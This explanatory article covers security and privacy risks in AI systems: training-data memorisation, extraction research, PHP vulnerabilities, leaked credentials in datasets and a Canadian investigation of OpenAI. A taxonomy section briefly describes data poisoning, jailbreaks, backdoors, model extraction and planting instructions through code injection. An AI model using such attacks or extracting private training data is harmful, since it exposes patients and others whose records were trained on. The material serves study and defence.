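# Combined software and data risks in AI systems

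## What is a trained model, and what does software security protect?

A trained AI model is a large set of numbers that a program uses to turn inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers from examples. When in use, the model runs inside a software system and shares that system's weaknesses. It can also retain pieces of its training examples, which gives it some of the confidentiality problems of a database. Exploiting one kind of weakness can help an attacker exploit the other. For example, a flaw in a web server may let an intruder copy a model, and the intruder may then be able to extract personal records from the copy that were in its training data.

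### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The patient went home on", it might give "Monday" a probability of 0.1 and "oxygen" 0.03. The surrounding program picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

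A model turns its input into probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers in that chain that training sets. This is the main difference from ordinary programming. *Threat Modeling for AI*, a paper from the chipmaker Intel (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), says that a conventional developer writes the rules that turn data into results, while an AI developer supplies data from which an algorithm infers them. The paper adds that this is why AI decisions are often hard to explain and AI systems hard to validate.

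Training starts from more or less random weights. The training program feeds the model a text and measures how badly it predicted each token, using a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. The program then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this process many times, and for a large model the training text contains trillions of tokens.

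The loss on a given text can fall to zero only if the model gives every token a probability of 1, in which case it could recite the text. Developers mostly want the model to learn patterns that carry over to new text, and a large model falls well short of being able to recite most of its training data. But the loss formula does not distinguish between learning how discharge letters are usually written and learning one particular letter, so normal training can result in memorisation, the encoding of specific training data in the weights.

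Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller dataset that is often private.

### A hospital's chatbot

Suppose a hospital downloads an open model, one whose weights are available to anyone, and fine-tunes it on 10,000 discharge letters, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. It then offers the fine-tuned model to staff as a chatbot that helps them draft new letters.

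The system that the staff use has three parts: conventional code, the model's weights and the training data. In the code, a loader reads the model file from disk into memory, a server passes questions to the model, and an application shows the answers and checks who has logged in. A model file often comes with its own configuration and code, some of which may run as soon as the loader opens the file. The weights determine the answers. Nobody installed the 10,000 training letters on the chatbot's server, but some of their contents may be there if the weights have retained them.

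What an outsider can learn from this system depends a good deal on their kind of access. A nurse who types questions into the chatbot has black-box access, which means she can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means having the weights, which makes it possible to compute every internal value of the model and to run it on a private machine with no login, usage log or limit on the number of questions. The hospital's IT department has white-box access, and so does a thief who copies the weights file. If the model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

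Some services fall between the two and return the model's probabilities along with its text. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat such details as an asset separate from the output, because attacks on AI systems often need them.

### What software security protects

Security engineers traditionally have three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that it works when someone needs it. At the hospital, a stranger reading the letters would compromise confidentiality, a stranger altering the weights so that the chatbot recommends wrong doses would compromise integrity, and a crash during the night shift would compromise availability.

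Confidentiality and integrity are rather coarse categories for a model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues split confidentiality into four capabilities that an attacker might gain over an asset: reading all of it, reading part of it, inferring its properties from some observable effect, or only observing whether and how often the system uses it. A burglar in the hospital's archive can read all of the letters. Someone who questions the chatbot starts by inferring properties of the letters, and may then be able to read parts of them by reconstructing pieces of text. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide integrity in a similar way. A person who can make arbitrary changes to the training data can influence the model but does not thereby control it. That influence is still useful to an attacker, and an organisation that asks only whether anyone can read the database will miss it.

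Many breaches begin with a flaw in conventional code, and the industry has a routine for fixing such flaws. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately, the maintainers release a new version with a fix, and everyone who runs the old version updates. PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, went through this whole process publicly in October 2026. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif found the first of two critical flaws in August with the help of an OpenAI model, and Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later. The flaws were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers also noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not exploit them.

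An attacker could make PHP run out of memory in a way that corrupted the memory's contents and, under certain conditions, could then run code on the server without logging in. Because AI models can now build an attack on a new flaw very quickly, the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready. They nearly succeeded, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), but on 20 October PHP's maintainers had to warn users before they had a fix. In *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to find every system that ran PHP, watch those facing the internet, and consider taking offline any they could not fix immediately. Many took systems offline, including the UK government, which had 32 services offline (Xinhua, 2026, *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat*).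 A minister said the disruption was mainly precautionary.

The fixed versions of PHP came out on 21 October, and sites had to install them before attackers worked out how to exploit the flaws. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reported that most attackers can then use AI to produce a working exploit in under an hour. Only PHP 8.2 and later were getting patches, and a researcher whom Greig interviewed estimated that roughly half of all PHP sites ran older versions. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

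The feared wave of mass hacks largely did not happen, but in November PHP fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, one of them resulted from an incomplete repair of the October flaws.

Britain's NCSC told organisations that could not update immediately to check for signs of compromise, including backdoors that attackers had installed, before they upgraded. This advice is especially important for a system that contains a model. An update fixes the vulnerability but does not undo an earlier intrusion. Suppose the hospital's chatbot page ran on PHP, and an intruder got in on 18 October and copied the model file. The update on 21 October would repair the server, but it would not retrieve the copy or change the weights, which would still contain whatever they had retained of the letters.

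### Where a model differs from a program

Ordinary program code seldom contains the records used to develop it. The hospital's billing software may have been tested on thousands of real invoices, but a thief who copies the program gets none of them. A trained model, however, may contain some of its training records, so copying it, or just querying it, can disclose data. Some models will disclose nothing of interest, and how often others disclose data has to be measured.

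Programs can also contain secrets. Developers leave passwords and access keys in source code, and products occasionally ship with test files that contain real names. But a developer put each of these secrets in a specific place, usually against the organization's rules, and can find it with a search and delete it. A model can retain secrets without any such mistake, and an engineer can't point to a line in the weights that holds a particular person's letter.

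Older practical advice shows how easy this is to miss. In 2022 the engineer Pete Warden, in *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?*, told companies to treat training data like source code and model files like compiled executables, the machine-readable programs that customers receive. Warden had helped hundreds of teams ship machine-learning products, and their executives mostly feared that a competitor would copy a feature. The comparison works well for that threat. A rival who obtains a model file can run it and see its general structure, but will usually struggle to adapt it to new needs without the training data.

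A privacy attacker can do harm by recovering a single letter with a name and a diagnosis in it, even if the other 9,999 are beyond recovery. The cow comparison is also misleading for models that stay on a company's own servers. Warden considers these easier to protect in many ways, since outsiders never get the file. That is reasonable for a trade secret but only partly reassuring for patient records, because the model's answers can reveal them.

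Warden's own method for catching copycats relies on a model's ability to retain odd details. The developer adds strange examples to the training data so that, for example, an image model always labels a certain coffee chain's logo "Duck". If a rival's product does the same, the rival has copied the weights, and Warden expects the quirk to survive small changes to them. The quirk is a trace of specific training examples, though not a stored document, and anyone who knows which input to use can bring it out.

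### Four directions of attack

Data can shape a model and a model can reveal data, so it makes sense to sort attacks by which of the two the attacker uses and which one the attack harms. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts them this way into four directions. The hospital examples in the table are illustrative.

| Direction | Attacks in this group | At the hospital |
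|---|---|---|
| Data to data | Decrypting data without the key; removing watermarks (hidden marks of ownership) | A thief breaks the encryption on the archive of letters |
| Data to model | Data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data); harmful fine-tuning; jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety rules) | Someone slips false letters into the 10,000 |
| Model to data | Extraction of training text; membership inference (testing whether a record was in the training data); model inversion (reconstructing features of the data) | A user gets the chatbot to reproduce part of a letter |
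| Model to model | Imitating a model by querying it many times and training a copy on its answers | An outsider builds a cheap replica of the chatbot |

Wang and Luan call the attack in the last row "model extraction". It differs from training data extraction because the attacker gets a working imitation of the model, but not necessarily any of its training text.

The leak itself belongs in the third row, but the survey's more useful point is that the rows affect one another. Poisoning a model's training data can make membership inference against it much easier, so an attacker who can change the dataset may later be able to learn what it contains. An attacker can also use an imitation of a model to practise reconstructing the original's training data. But one attack can also hinder another. Wang and Luan cite work in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model, made the model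 harder to imitate.

All four arrows run between data and models, so the scheme has no separate category for conventional software, such as the PHP page through which the hospital's intruder entered. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues include flaws in ordinary hardware and software alongside flaws peculiar to AI, and they expect each kind to make the other more dangerous. For instance, a code-injection flaw in an application might let an attacker alter the text that reaches the model and so plant instructions in it. A manipulated model can also make a conventional breach worse, and the scope for this grows as companies let AI agents write and run scripts on their systems.

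## Does a model store its training data?

A trained model stores some of its training data, in the sense that its weights make certain passages far more probable than they would be if the data had not included them. Training lowers the loss on each text it uses, which means it raises that text's probability. One training step on one discharge letter changes very little, and later steps on other texts may cancel the change. But if the letter is repeated many times in training, its exact wording can become much more probable than that of a similar made-up letter.

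Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, say that a model's weights hold statistical relationships, in a different format from the records in an ordinary database. When a model has memorised a work, these relationships are strong enough that the model could, in many circumstances, generate the work.

### The probability of a passage

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

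p(x₁, …, xₖ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₖ | prompt, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Small differences in the probability of each token compound quickly over a passage. If a passage has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the value of n at which this chance is 0.95.

| Probability of each token | Probability of 50 tokens | Tries for a 95% chance of appearing |
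|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 580 |
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

For small p, the number of tries is roughly 3/p. At a thousand tries a second, the passage in the bottom row would take about 100,000 years to appear.

These figures assume that the program picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. If every token in a passage has a probability of 0.9, the program produces the passage on the first attempt, because no other token can have a probability above 0.1. Someone who can read the model's probabilities does not need to generate anything, since running the passage through the model once gives its exact probability.

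### What makes memorisation more likely

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorization. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data containing 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. Training went through the data three times, so ten copies meant thirty exposures. The researchers then gave each model the text that had preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced the right one. No number of copies was safe or unsafe for all four models. LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced at least half of the values that appeared ten times in the data. Gemma-3-1B needed 50 copies to reach half, and VaultGemma-1B did not reach half even then. VaultGemma's developers had originally trained it with differential privacy, a mathematical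 limit on how much any one record can affect a model, but that guarantee did not cover the fine-tuning data.

A model can memorise text from near-copies as well as exact ones. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, cites earlier findings that near-copies add to memorisation at about 0.8 of the rate of exact copies, and that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Hospital letters are full of near-copies, because a patient with twenty admissions has twenty letters with the same name and address and much the same medical history.

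A model can reproduce some passages that appear only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages of at least 50 tokens that a model called Comma copied from its training data when it generated text without a prompt. The first 50 tokens of the median passage appeared 25 times in the data, but for 18% of the passages they appeared only once.

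Larger models also memorise more. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of four sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and counted how often it produced the next 25 exactly. The count rose from 76,648 in the smallest model to 175,813 in the largest, which had 2.8 billion weights. Part of that rise could be due to better prediction, since larger models also complete more text that they were never trained on.

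On average, a model reproduces common text more easily than rare text. But when *Memory Dial* (2026) adjusted training to favour memorisation, the model's loss decreased most on rare sequences. A plausible reason is that a model can work out a common phrase from thousands of other texts but can predict a rare one correctly only by memorising it.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorisation is necessary for high accuracy on some kinds of data, so better training may not remove it.

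Suppose the hospital trains a model to name the diagnosis from a description of symptoms, and only one of its 10,000 letters concerns a certain rare disease, so the model can learn what that disease looks like only from that letter. Retaining the case will improve the model's accuracy on any later patients with the disease, but is useless if there are none. A single example is not enough to predict whether similar cases will appear, so a model has to retain the useless cases as well to get the benefit of the useful ones.

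This matters because one-off cases are a substantial part of many real datasets, which have a long tail of categories that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 categories, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one from their category. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten possible labels.

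Feldman defines an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model trained with the example labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If the model names the rare disease correctly 95% of the time with the letter in its training data and 10% of the time without it, the letter's score is 0.85. Experiments support the idea that such memorisation is useful. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that neural networks memorise some training images that significantly improve their accuracy on similar-looking new ones.

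However, the theorem concerns labels, which contain much less information than a letter. To recognise the next case, the model needs the link between the symptoms and the disease, but not the patient's name or the doctor's phrasing. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. Feldman's argument is therefore a good reason to expect accurate models to depend on some individual records, but it does not explain why they reproduce text word for word. It also raises a privacy concern, because the records most worth retaining are those of patients with unusual conditions, who are often the easiest to identify.

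### Telling memorisation from good prediction

A model can assign a high probability to text it has not memorised. After "The patient was discharged in a stable", any competent model will continue with "condition", whether or not it was trained on that letter. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* to settle such cases by running the same procedure on comparable text that was not in the training data.

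Researchers used a deliberately silly test to show why memorisation tests need a comparison with text the model wasn't trained on. They told a version of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it repeated 70.1% of them exactly. With 3,000 passages from after its training ended, the figure was 70.6%. The first number alone might look like massive memorisation, but the model was just copying its prompt.

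Their conformal test turns the comparison into a rule with a known error rate. The researcher collects control passages that resemble the passages under test in source, format and length, but that cannot have been in the training data. The researcher then computes the model's probability for each control, sorts these scores from high to low, and decides how many false positives to accept. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, and a passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher.

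If a passage was not in the training data and otherwise resembles the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds regardless of why some text is easy to predict. A prompt that makes all text easier to reproduce also raises the control scores, and therefore the threshold.

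The guarantee depends on the controls. If they are inherently harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag passages the model has not memorised. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold may be too high and the test will miss memorised passages. A passage that falls short of the threshold may also be memorised in a way that this prompt does not reveal.

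Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were not. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
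| Training passages that greedy decoding continues exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to count as memorised, at 0.1% false positives | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages shown to be memorised, minus expected false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent success rate. Exact 50-token continuations are much rarer, but the model almost never produces them for unseen text, so even a low probability of producing one is good evidence of memorisation. The bottom row therefore shows more memorisation for the longer continuations, although the model reproduces fewer of them.

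The same correction helps with the question of model size. With 1% false positives, the share of passages shown to be memorised was 7.6% for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, 9.1% for the 13-billion and 11.4% for the 32-billion version, so better prediction does not account for the whole effect. At the stricter 0.1% level, the two larger models tied at 3.7%. (These runs used a slightly different way of picking tokens from the one in the table.)

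Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticised a paper that claimed to extract large parts of copyrighted books from fine-tuned models. The paper counted matches as short as five words and had no controls on text the models had not been trained on. The usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the paper in copyright cases.

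### Memorised but out of reach

A single book has no larger population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They took four books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 and paired each with a book by the same author published after the data's cutoff in December 2023, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 book *The Secret of Secrets*. At many overlapping positions in each book, they computed the model's probability of the next 50 tokens given the previous 50. They removed passages in which the newer book quoted older text, such as the repeated quotations of Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The threshold for the older book was then the highest remaining probability in the newer one, rounded up to the next power of ten.

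For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Passages above the threshold made up more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data but showed practically no memorisation.

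Even a very small probability can be evidence of what a model's weights encode. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹, or about 0.38 per token when spread evenly over 50 tokens, and none of the new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded it. A 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with 0.5 per token would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. That is around a million times the threshold, which strongly suggests that the weights encode something specific to the passage. But as the first table shows, the passage would still take some 3 × 10¹⁵ tries to appear.

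A passage needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.81 per token, to have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 queries. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* reaches that level verbatim, or 18.7% if up to five tokens in each passage may differ. About another 56% of the book counts as memorised because the model gives it probabilities too high for unseen text, but they are too low for anyone to obtain the exact words by repeated sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest using "extractable memorisation" only for text that passes the comparison and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of queries.

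The limit of 100,000 tries is only an illustration, and random sampling is not always the best method. A search that keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples. It recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim, including 1.8% that random sampling would not have produced within 100,000 tries.

The pairing of books has no certified error rate, and a famous novel differs from a new one in more than its presence in the training data. The web has many summaries and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*, which may make some of its sentences easier to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on the book. Still, the result does not depend on borderline passages, since 55.6% of the book remained above the threshold when the researchers raised it by a factor of 100,000.

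### How much the weights can hold

A model can memorise only a limited amount of data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimated the limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits of information, or 704 bits per 64-token sequence. The researchers calculated how many bits the trained model would save them in recording the data. As they enlarged the dataset, this saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

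Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 for random labels. These figures are best read as rough capacities for particular kinds of model and data.

At roughly 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Such a model can't contain more than a small fraction of its training data verbatim. But a private dataset can be much smaller. If the hospital's 10,000 letters average 3,000 characters, they come to 30 megabytes, less than 1% of the estimated capacity. Lack of space would not prevent the fine-tuned model from memorising the letters, though it won't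 necessarily do so, because its weights already encode a great deal else.

### The dispute over reproduction as evidence

Both Morris and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that a model must have memorised whatever it reproduces.

Morris and colleagues point out that a model can answer a sum correctly without having seen it before, and that a well-chosen prompt can get a model to output almost any string. They also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With small datasets, the models could complete every training passage when given a long enough opening. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages outside the training data. They concluded that when a deduplicated dataset is large enough, all successful extraction is due to generalisation.

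To test whether a model stores its training data, Liu and colleagues collected the 50-token sequences that a model could complete, removed every exact occurrence from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When they also removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, the figure fell to about 1%.

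In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a recent text, for example with about half the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion weights then produced the original word for word. None of the garbled versions contained a long run of the original, so a search of the training data for exact matches would have found nothing.

Cooper and colleagues reply that these experiments treat text as absent from training even when close variants of it were present. If a model trained on thirty slightly different copies of a passage completes the thirty-first, they would call that memorisation. In their Wikipedia experiment, removing just 12 of the 5,000 supposedly unseen passages, which turned out to contain older text, raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

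The reply to the deletion experiment is convincing, partly because Liu and colleagues found the near-duplicates themselves. They searched the training data for a random selection of the sequences that survived exact deletion, and every one had a near-duplicate. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the design with another model, likewise found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many variants. Liu and colleagues also claim less than their critics attribute to them. They argue mainly that matching short runs of tokens is a poor way to define what was in the training data. One researcher, Percy Liang, is an author of both papers.

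The reply is less decisive against Morris and colleagues, who took extra care to remove duplicates. Near-duplicates may well have remained, but Cooper and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without them. The two results can also both be right. Morris and colleagues describe what happens to the average passage in a large dataset with little repetition, and even in the Wikipedia test only a few per cent of passages showed memorisation. A popular novel is repeated much more than the average passage, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. For private data, it matters which case a record resembles, and a patient's details that recur in twenty letters are closer to the novel.

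### In what sense the weights are a database

Like a database, a model's weights can hold information about particular records, and the right input can retrieve some of it, occasionally word for word. Whether the weights legally count as a copy is a separate question.

The weights lack almost everything that makes a database convenient. The hospital's patient system can list its records, find one by name, return it complete and delete it, but the weights have no list and no entry for each patient. They store some passages more strongly than others, so the chatbot may reproduce one letter at the first attempt, another after 600 attempts and a third never, even though the weights demonstrably encode part of the third. If a doctor searches the patient system for someone who was never admitted, it returns nothing, whereas the chatbot may respond to the same name with a fluent letter about an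 invented illness, without any sign in the text that the letter is invented.

These differences make it hard for an outsider to know what they have found, and for the hospital to know what it is holding. The hospital can sometimes show that a particular letter is in the weights, but a thousand failed attempts to produce the letter do not show that it is absent.

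## What sensitive data end up in models?

Almost anything that people post on the web or type into a chatbot can end up in a model's training data, including diagnoses, gossip about neighbours, details about children and working passwords. A hospital that trains a model on 10,000 letters knows which letters it used, but the developer of a large general model trains it on trillions of words and cannot check them one by one.

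### How the data get in

The most detailed official account of one company's data sources comes from a joint investigation of OpenAI by Canada's federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company gets its training data from public websites, licensed collections, users' conversations with ChatGPT, and example conversations that its staff and contractors write.

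According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, supplied more than 99% of the text used to pre-train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, on general text, before any fine-tuning. OpenAI gets some of the scraped text from organisations that have already collected it, such as the non-profit Common Crawl, and collects the rest with its own program, GPTBot. Website owners can tell GPTBot not to scrape their sites, but OpenAI launched it only in August 2023, after collecting most of the web text for both models. Someone whose illness is mentioned on another person's blog also has no say in what the blog's owner allows.

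The rest of the pre-training text came from licensed collections, including those of media outlets and specialist publishers. OpenAI has since announced agreements with The Associated Press, News Corp and the discussion site Reddit. A licence gives the publisher's permission to use the text, but the people who appear in the articles and posts are not party to it.

Conversations with chatbots are a much smaller source but often more intimate. OpenAI uses some of them for fine-tuning unless the user opts out, and excludes business customers' conversations by default. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, including some that users had asked ChatGPT to keep to itself, and rate ChatGPT's possible replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but some prompts come with a summary of ChatGPT's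 memory of the user, which may include where the person lives. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model that removes personal information, but acknowledges that this model can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references.

Chatbot conversations can also end up on the public web, where scrapers can collect them. The AI Incident Database's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) covers more than 100,000 conversations that became public because search engines and web archives collected the links people used to share them. Google stopped indexing ChatGPT's share links, but that did not remove the archived copies.

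An organisation that fine-tunes a model on private records puts sensitive data into it deliberately. For example, a hospital might train a chatbot on discharge letters because it wants the chatbot to learn from them. The hospital controls this source completely, so it can remove names before training or decide not to train at all.

### Working passwords in public datasets

Many developers get training data from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The company Truffle Security scanned every public dataset there for credentials, meaning passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program log in. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reported that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

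Truffle Security checked what some of the credentials could open, but says it looked only at information such as database size and did not read or download any contents.

| Type of credential | Number that worked | What they gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data |
| Google Cloud service keys | 8,557 | 3,811 projects, some apparently for healthcare or payment applications |
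| Slack and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Messaging accounts, many of them tied to a named organisation |
| Amazon cloud keys | 3,343 | Storage that included at least 51.7 terabytes closed to the public |
| GitHub tokens | 349 | Code that other people install; 223 of the tokens allowed changes to it |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Packaged software, which a thief could replace with a tampered version |

Many of the databases were trivial, with names that suggested tutorials and to-do lists. The median database running on MongoDB, a common database program, held 2.8 megabytes. The largest held 617.7 gigabytes. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, which the company estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

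Truffle Security sells tools that scan for leaked secrets, so it benefits commercially from reporting large numbers. However, it counted only credentials that worked, which is much stricter than counting strings that look like passwords.

A credential in a dataset may not end up in a model, either because nobody has trained on the dataset or because the model that did has not memorised the credential. Memorisation is more likely when a credential is repeated. One of the Amazon keys, which belonged to a Brazilian lending company, appears many times because someone pasted code containing it into a chatbot, the conversation became part of a public collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M, and other users put about 18 copies on Hugging Face. The copies add to the risk only if a developer trains on several of them without removing the duplicates.

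It is far easier for a thief to find these credentials by downloading the datasets and searching them than by extracting them from a model. The owner of a leaked key can cancel it, which makes every copy useless, including any in a model's weights, but a patient has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

### What went into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The Canadian regulators concluded that the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "necessarily included" significant amounts of personal information. They mentioned medical information, people's opinions on sensitive subjects and on each other, and information about children.

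The word "necessarily" marks this as an inference. OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality among its reasons, so they relied on its written answers, interviews with its employees and their own tests of ChatGPT. The inference is safe because OpenAI told them it had not excluded social media, websites aimed at children, or websites that might hold sensitive information about other vulnerable groups. It excluded so few categories of website that discussion forums were probably in the data too.

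For GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, OpenAI tried to avoid pirated text and removed duplicates, spam, hate speech and other harmful content from the training data. From GPT-4 onwards, it also removed some websites dedicated to listing personal information, such as checkpeople.com. Removing these sites excludes directories of names and addresses, but not a forum post in which someone describes her sister's breakdown. For later models, OpenAI used a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details within a page, but it did not use this tool for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

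OpenAI called the personal information in its data "incidental" to the goal of collecting varied text. The regulators rejected that description, though they accepted that the company did not specifically target personal information. OpenAI also argued that removing all of it would be neither feasible nor desirable, because a model has to learn how such details fit into a sentence, and Quebec's regulator largely agreed. All four regulators still found the collection from websites and licensed sources too broad. They cited OpenAI's new masking tool as evidence that a less invasive method would have been available at comparable cost. This argument is the weakest step in their reasoning, because a tool that worked by the time of the investigation might not have been practical when OpenAI trained the two models. However, the finding also rests on the amount and sensitivity of the data, which do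 not depend on the tool.

The regulators were more lenient about conversations. OpenAI had separated them from user accounts and used another company's tool to filter out some kinds of identifying information before fine-tuning. The regulators considered this use proportionate, although some sensitive information could still get through.

In its defence, OpenAI said that personal information in ChatGPT's answers would most likely be there because it appears widely across the internet, not because it appeared on a single page. This fits the evidence that models are more likely to memorise repeated text, though they also reproduce some text that appeared only once in their training data. The regulators replied that widely available information may still be false, and that being able to access it does not give a company unlimited permission to use it. They also said that OpenAI's data collection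 had increased privacy risks, including accidental disclosure in a model's answers.

### Consent, retention and deletion

OpenAI claimed implied consent, meaning that people had agreed through their behaviour without being asked. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators rejected this for both scraped text and chats. In their view, OpenAI needed express consent because the data were likely to include sensitive information and few people at the time would have expected a company to train a model on their old posts, or human trainers to read their chats. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had not sufficiently documented how it met the consent rules for scraped text. It also wanted the use of chats for training to be off by default.

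The company had no final retention policy when it released the models. It kept scraped text for as long as it needed to train successive models, with no schedule for deletion. A copy of the training text is a separate risk because an intruder who steals it gets every document in full, including those no model has memorised.

When people asked OpenAI to delete their information from a model, it replied that removing specific information from a trained model was not currently feasible. It said that training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and that its models "do not contain or store copies" of the data they learned from. The description of training is sound, but the claim about copies is hard to reconcile with the memorisation that researchers have measured in other models.

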